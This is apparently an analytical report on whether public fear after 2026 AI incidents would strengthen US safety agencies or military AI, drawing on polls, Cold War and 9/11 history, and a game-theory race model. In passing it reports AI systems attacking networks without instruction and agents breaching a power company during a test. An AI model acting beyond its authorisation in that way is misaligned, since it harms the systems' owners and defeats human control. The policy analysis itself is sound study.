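Even then, the effect of an image might fade before Congress passed a law. In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Greece. Slovic and colleagues found that donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees soared, then fell back within weeks, although the war continued.

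### What Americans told pollsters

Americans were already worried about AI in 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it, with 14% against. The poll's sponsor, a think tank that favours caution, may have influenced the questions. Still, broad public support does not seem to be enough to create a new agency, since it existed three years before the Hugging Face breach and Congress did not act on it then.

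Several pollsters asked about AI again in autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

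| Poll | Date | Question, paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 1,001 voters (Axios) | 18–21 July 2023 | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Pew Research Center, 5,023 adults | June 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% both equally |
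| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults (The Straits Times) | 17–20 September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Released 30 September 2026 | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC, US adults (Los Angeles Times) | Released October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

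These results do not show that the summer's incidents made people much more afraid. Support for slowing AI was lower in September 2026 than in July 2023, though the comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed. About a third of the 2026 respondents gave no opinion. Among those who took a side, 90% favoured slowing down in 2023 and 81% in 2026.

A better comparison would use one question that a pollster asked both before and after July 2026. Reuters/Ipsos had asked since March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The share who thought so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest in the series. Each poll had about 1,300 respondents, so a difference of up to roughly four points could easily be due to chance. The breach alone also could not easily explain the rise, because OpenAI had admitted responsibility for it before the August poll. News of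 Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came between the two polls and is at least as plausible a cause.

In Slovic's terms, the breach should have been a strong signal even though no one died, because it was an accident in a system that few people understand. But the public response was apparently modest. Perhaps people who already distrusted AI learned little from it, or perhaps the public reacts strongly only to something more dreadful than stolen files.

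CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a mid-September survey of 2,051 American adults. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely. The table includes no question about whether people expect AI to hurt them or their families, which would measure fear better than questions about general concern.

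Experiments could separate the effect of an AI incident from the effect of other news, but few researchers have run similar experiments. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. They showed participants different accounts of AI's risks and found that even dramatic warnings did not distract them from present problems such as job losses and discrimination. Participants worried more about these problems than about extinction. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they described an AI incident to participants and then measured support for a new security agency.

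### A calm public after Sputnik

The American reaction to Sputnik counts against the idea that public fear is necessary. In October 1958 the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed a year of polls for a seminar in Washington, recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). He concluded that if there had been any trauma, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public."

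His figures mostly support him. In one national poll, 13% of people believed the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% thought the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days. Gallup found that 60% of a sample from Washington and Chicago expected Americans to make the next great advance, and only half thought Sputnik had damaged American prestige.

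Other evidence suggests the public was less relaxed. American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets, and that *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky". The Gallup figure roughly matches Michael's national poll, in which 49% thought the country was behind. The accounts differ mainly on how much this frightened people. Timing may also matter, since some of Michael's figures come from the first weeks, before the American launch failure in December.

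According to Michael, officials mistook the newspapers' alarm for the public's. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* adds that the furor over Sputnik took several days to build, as commentators worked out what the satellite meant for national security. Five days after the launch, Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik posed "no additional threat", but he could not calm Congress. This suggests that legislators may respond to the fear they think voters feel. The same could happen with AI if frightening headlines reached Congress before any reliable polls did.

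NSC-68 is an even clearer case of officials acting without public fear of the particular danger they had in mind. President Truman received this top-secret report in April 1950. In it, officials from the State and Defense departments argued for a huge military build-up against the Soviet Union. The report was meant to frighten other officials. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". The government did not declassify it until 1975.

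But Truman asked what the programme would cost and did not approve it until September 1950, after North Korea had invaded the South. Congress then more than tripled the defence budget he originally planned. A secret report was enough for officials to agree on what they wanted, but they got the money only after a war that everyone could see.

Smaller changes need even less public involvement. Truman set up the National Security Agency in secret, and the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without public alarm prompting it. Neither step required a new law.

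### Fear, anger and salience

People may also feel anger rather than fear after a shock. In an experiment in late 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues had some Americans focus on what made them afraid about 9/11 and others on what made them angry. Fear raised people's estimates of the risk of further attacks, while anger lowered them. The angry group was more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas, and the frightened group was more supportive of closer ties with Muslim countries.

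Leonie Huddy and colleagues found a similar split in a national survey after the attacks. People who thought another attack was likely tended to support military action abroad, but people who felt anxious tended to oppose it.

Anger over AI would probably have different targets. Most Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People angry with a company may want courts to punish it, while people who fear another escape would have more reason to want inspectors and government testing.

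Salience is the importance people give an issue relative to others. A person can find AI alarming when a pollster asks and still vote on the price of food. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health, even though many said they were worried about it. Low salience would explain why large majorities in favor of regulation have had so little effect, because a politician who ignores them loses few votes.

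In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, most voters said AI and data centres were an important factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with a local dispute over noise and electricity, and asking about a subject by name makes it seem more important. It would matter more to Congress if voters gave AI higher priority than if a few more percent said they were concerned about it. Pollsters could detect that change by asking people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list.

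### Whether fear starts a reorganization or only permits it

A reorganization does not seem to require public fear. After Sputnik, officials and commentators were alarmed before most of the public was, and NSC-68 laid out its plan before the Korean War. Widespread concern is not enough either. Americans have wanted more control over AI since at least 2023, but that has not led to a reorganization.

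It is more plausible that fear speeds up legislation. The bill for a homeland security department made no progress until 9/11, when Gallup found that more than half of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. That share had fallen below 40% by September 2002, two months before the Homeland Security Act became law. Fear may have put the bill on the agenda, but it did not have to last until the final vote. By then the bill had become an issue in the midterm elections, and Republicans had accused Democrats who resisted the president's version of being weak on security. Opponents had reason to fear losing their seats even if voters were less afraid of another attack.

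Fear also makes it easier for officials to do what they already want, because objecting becomes politically risky. This probably explains the Korean War build-up better than public demand does, since few Americans could have known what NSC-68 recommended. For AI, the same effect would help only if it changed the president's mind or won over enough Republicans in the next Congress to override his veto. In the October AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A frightening incident would have to change the minds of Republican voters in particular, or at least convince their representatives that it had.

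## Would a shock strengthen safety bodies or military AI development?

A rapid reorganization after a frightening AI incident could strengthen either safety bodies or military AI development, because officials would use the incident to pursue goals they already have. Some would use it to create inspectors who could stop a dangerous model, while others would use it to justify building stronger models before China does.

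### Why a shock might speed up military AI

Securitization theory gives one reason to expect a shock to accelerate military AI development. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, who developed the theory in the 1990s, held that a leader must first convince an audience of the threat. The government can then more easily justify emergency spending or secret programmes. Wæver generally thought this a bad way to handle a problem because it cuts short ordinary political debate.

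Defence agencies have an advantage after a shock because they already have large budgets, staff with security clearances and contracts with AI companies, whereas a new safety agency would still have to hire inspectors. Secrecy also protects a military programme, because critics can't object to a programme they don't know about. And if a rival might be close behind, time spent on safety testing looks like a harmful delay.

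In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, months before that summer's incidents, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the task of making AI systems do what people intend. The strategy also called for contracts that allow any lawful use of a company's models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute led the Pentagon to label the company a "supply chain risk".

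### The "suicide region" model

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) makes a more formal argument that a shock would not slow the race. The paper, first circulated in December 2025, models two countries competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Suppose AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time t spent on safety research: π = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D. The leader deploys first, and the follower keeps a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

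Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the term (1 − π)D, because a disaster would hurt the follower as much as the leader. A country prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is the larger one. Subtracting one from the other removes D, so leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Leading has a positive payoff, however, only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

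Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this region, each country would deploy AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse possible disaster (a larger D) raises only the upper limit, so the region grows.

As an invented example, let I = 1, π = 50%, S = 0 and D = 10. Countries then want to lead if V is above 2, but leading has a positive payoff only if V is above 12. If V is 5, the expected payoff is −3.5 for the leader and −5 for the follower, so both lose, but the leader loses 1.5 less. Raising D to 100 changes the payoffs to −48.5 and −50, and the gap remains 1.5.

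On this account, a warning shot makes both countries raise their estimates of D, which does not change whether they want to go first. It can even speed up the race if a country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Let π₁ be the chance that its own system is safe and π₂ the chance that its rival's is. With S = 0, the country prefers to lead when

V > (I − D(π₁ − π₂)) / π₁.

If π₁ is 50% and π₂ is 45%, the lower limit in the example falls from 2 to 1. If a warning shot then doubles the estimate of D to 20, the limit falls to zero, and the country would deploy a system of almost no value just to stop its rival from going first.

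The same equation can also give the opposite result. Suppose the incident happened in the country's own laboratory and convinced its leaders that the rival was safer, with π₁ at 45% and π₂ at 50%. Doubling D then raises the limit from about 3.3 to 4.4, so the country waits longer. The effect of an incident can therefore depend on whose system failed, even in a model that leaves out politics.

### Which assumptions carry the result

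The result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If V is 5 and neither country deploys, both get zero, which is much better than −3.5. A country that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, and the size of D would matter again. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that restraint can be stable when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the study models a choice made before the race begins, whereas the "suicide region" describes a race already under way.

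Inspection could help settle this disagreement by letting each government see whether the other was holding back. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would let the leading country slow down while its rival was far behind. Near the end of the race, however, monitoring could speed up development, because a country that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

Another important assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower kept a quarter of the value, the lower limit in the example would double to 4. With an even split, neither country would gain by going first.

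A warning shot could change beliefs about π, the chance that a system is safe, as well as about D. If both countries lowered their estimate of π from 50% to 25%, the lower limit would again rise from 2 to 4. That is still far too low for safety, but a warning shot that revealed how often systems fail would slow the race somewhat.

Tan allows that a severe warning shot could matter if it led governments to change the payoffs. One proposal is to make a developer post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to equal 2D to make the leader weigh the harm to both countries. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still cause some delay. This way out of the race would require a safety institution to issue the certificates.

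The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it cannot show which agencies would gain from a shock. It supports the case for acceleration only indirectly, by explaining why leaders might ignore a danger they believe in. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 despite having rivals, which is slight evidence against the model, though they paused only some of their work.

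### Why a shock might strengthen safety bodies

Enemies can benefit from each other's safety, and some of the best evidence comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The conventions that followed Chernobyl extended the idea of notification to power plant accidents.

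Accidents can also lead to domestic reporting requirements and investigative bodies. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and another Union Carbide plant leaked in West Virginia the following August. In October 1986 Congress required companies to tell local officials and the public about hazardous chemicals. A 1990 law created a permanent board to investigate chemical accidents, although it did not start work until 1998. An AI accident at an American company would resemble Bhopal more than 9/11. But this evidence is about environmental laws, and no security agency gained much from them.

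The same shock can strengthen both safety bodies and military development. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet leaders wanted both the hotline with Washington and more missiles. The Soviet nuclear stockpile more than tripled between 1962 and 1970, partly because they had decided never again to face the Americans from a position of weakness.

A single agency can also handle both development and safety, though safety may suffer. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety.

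### Blame, plans and seats at the table

Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied 15 crises for a 2009 article on "crisis exploitation", the use of a crisis to win support or change policy. They describe how people compete to define how serious a crisis is, what caused it and who is responsible. Leaders in office prefer to blame something outside their control, while their critics look for a cause in the policies those leaders defended.

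An administration that had promised light regulation would therefore find an attack by foreign hackers easier to deal with than an accident at an American company. The attack would be a reason to strengthen cyber forces, while the accident would readily be blamed on weak oversight, making regulators the natural remedy. Boin and his co-authors also point to how long leaders have been in office and whether experts or politicians run the official inquiry. Fifteen cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

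Some people who work on AI policy draw a related lesson from the Iraq War, that a shock empowers a faction that already has a plan. George W. Bush had called for a humble foreign policy in his 2000 campaign, and his advisers disagreed about how to use American power. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld favoured removing hostile governments, Colin Powell was cautious, and Condoleezza Rice was more interested in Russia and China. None of them dominated before September 2001. The attacks seemed to confirm Cheney and Rumsfeld's warnings about dangerous regimes, and their view prevailed within the administration.

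On this view, officials drove the decision more than voters did. That is debatable, because polls within three months of 9/11 already found large majorities in favour of removing Saddam Hussein by force. But the lesson about plans doesn't depend on who drove the decision. If the analogy holds, an AI-assisted terrorist attack could empower people who mainly fear that AI will escape control, or people who want a national project to beat China, according to whose warnings it seemed to confirm.

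The Iraq War also shows that having a plan is not enough. In 2002 the State Department brought together Iraqi exiles and experts to plan for the country after Saddam, and they produced 13 volumes. The Pentagon, which ran the occupation, largely ignored their work. A good plan for AI inspections could likewise be ignored if the people who wrote it were not in the group advising the president.

### The response of autumn 2026

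The incidents of summer 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, were failures at American companies. If blame alone determined which institutions gained, safety bodies should have gained most. The table lists the main measures from that autumn, with four earlier ones for comparison. The direction given for each measure is a judgement, and "both" means the measure could serve either safety or acceleration.

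| Measure | Date | Direction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute renamed | June 2025 | Acceleration | 2 |
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | Safety | 3, within one state |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Safety | 3, within one state |
| Pentagon AI strategy | January 2026 | Acceleration | 2 |
| US-China incident channel | 25 September 2026 | Safety | 2 |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Both | 1 |
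| Executive Order 14434 | 29 September 2026 | Acceleration, mainly in tone | 2 |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced 30 September 2026 | Acceleration | 2 so far, 4 if set up in law |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Both | 2 |
| Justice Department task force | 5 November 2026 | Both | 2 |

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to set up internal controls, hire auditors and regularly discuss safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. At the unveiling, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord therefore also helps speed up AI development, because it gives the administration an answer to people who want binding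 rules.

Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in reports and letters. Its provisions, summarized in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), concern wording and give no agency new powers. The new name makes the technology sound like something to win, but a change in wording is weak evidence of where policy is going.

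### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force

The force has a stronger safety agenda than its name suggests. According to press accounts summarized by Hindustan Times, its charter lists risks to banking, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, much like the reporting duty that followed Bhopal. The report due after 120 days must cover civil liberties and standards for advanced models, but also the possible harm from too much regulation.

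Its leaders come mostly from security and business. Clayton, the chair, oversees the intelligence agencies and once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The three vice chairs are:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who used to be an executive at Uber;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, who was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

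According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as well as Vance and Hegseth. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The published lists include nobody from CAISI, although it tests advanced models for the government.

President Trump described the force's purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). His announcement mentioned consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations only as people for the force to consult. If membership matters as much as the Iraq case suggests, the force's report is likely to favour voluntary standards and a larger role for the intelligence agencies. Outlook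 India reports that those agencies had already sought more say in evaluating advanced models.

Clayton's background complicates this forecast because he might recommend more supervision than his colleagues would like. He has pointed to the risk-management methods of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples to follow for AI, and both bodies can make binding rules.

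The Justice Department's task force has a narrower focus on foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It could make AI safer by deterring theft and misuse. But the department described the danger as coming from "bad actors", although AI systems had attacked networks that summer without anyone telling them to. Boin and his co-authors would expect this kind of account from leaders in office. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the same department to create a different task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

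### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. The channel is the clearest safety measure of the autumn. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November.

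The Hugging Face breach shows why such a channel could be useful. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing would have no good way of knowing that nobody had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes the same problem and calls a hotline "a step in the right direction".

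Before the November talks, it was still unclear what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the term covered a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the line. The American-Soviet agreement of 1971 was more precise about what each side had to report. A warning is also useful only if the developer has noticed what its agents are doing, which took OpenAI nine days.

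After Trump and Xi met again in China in November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House had put it in writing. The two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so the incidents of 2026 may have sped up this diplomacy but did not start it.

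Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, thinks Trump was willing to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. This fits Tan's model, in which the side that is ahead can slow down if it knows its rival is well behind. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the near future. If he is right about Trump's reasons, a Chinese lead would make agreements harder to reach at a time when both countries had more reason to want them.

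### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The most ambitious new institution of the autumn is military. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones, robots and AI, led by a four-star officer. It would be the first new command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). It would also have "service-like authorities", which suggests it could buy equipment and develop forces somewhat as the Army or Navy does.

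The Pentagon began to staff the Autonomous Warfare Command at once. Hegseth chose Owen West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, to guide it for the first year, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Two weeks later he said that each armed service would create its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to launch the command in October 2027 and needs Congress's approval to do so, according to Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, published by an antiwar news site.

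Funding also favours military development over safety testing. The Pentagon had asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times its earlier spending, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The June order on testing frontier models for cyber skills provided no new money.

Hegseth also launched Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its leaders are Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. They have 120 days, according to Infostart's *Itt a sci-fi-hadsereg* (2026), so their findings are due in late January 2027, a few days before the Super Intelligence Force's report. Musk and Luckey run companies that could profit from more military spending on AI.

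The summer's incidents probably did not cause the new command, so it is not strong evidence that shocks favour the military. Hegseth justified the command by the spread of cheap, precise weapons, and the war in Ukraine had shown what drones could do. The budget request also predated the Hugging Face breach. The Ukrainian drone strike on Russian bombers in June 2025 is a more plausible trigger, but the command's planned launch is 28 months after the strike, too late for a rapid reorganization. The command is better evidence that a determined department with a plan can reorganize without a shock.

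### Changes that came before the shock

The US AI Safety Institute also changed without a disaster to trigger it. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023, and Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, after a new administration with different priorities had taken office. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he gave the centre the additional job of resisting "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology. It kept testing models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry.

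States passed AI safety laws in the same year, also without a disaster. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and normally to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill by Scott Wiener in 2024, and Wiener returned with a milder one. Wiener won a seat in the US House in November 2026 and wants federal safety requirements with independent checks, according to Crowell & Moring.

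These laws gave safety advocates a working set of reporting rules, which few of them had in Washington, and Congress could copy those rules after a shock. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in the midterms. More states may therefore pass similar laws. But a state cannot create a national security body, and a federal law could override the state laws.

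### After the midterms

The Democratic majorities will run the committee inquiries from January 2027, and they have a strong political incentive to blame the administration's light regulation for the incidents of 2026. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members also plans to assess AI incidents quickly and tell Congress what caused them. It has no legal powers, but it could influence whom people blame in the first days after an incident, when opinions are still forming.

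The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January was a set of limits on chip exports to China. Members of both parties wanted to add them to the annual defence bill, and both parties' leaders in the House supported this. One version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. According to Lau and colleagues, the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive gave the effort new momentum. The scandal involved a suspected foreign agent, and members had already drafted bills that they could add to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Within weeks, the scandal had done more for export controls than the Hugging Face breach had done for safety rules in five months.

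Most pending safety bills would strengthen existing departments. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill after the election to require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She might go ahead without her Republican co-author, which would make the bill stronger but harder to pass over a veto.

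Two proposals besides the ROOT CAUSE Act's investigations board involve a permanent new agency. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from its risks. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, has proposed an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. None of these had become law by early December, and a president who opposes regulation could veto them.

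The Autonomous Warfare Command faces no such obstacle in the White House. If the outgoing Congress does not approve it, Democrats will decide, and they could refuse or ask for something in return. A deal to create both the command and an inspection agency would give both factions what they want, much as the Soviet Union got both its hotline and its missiles.
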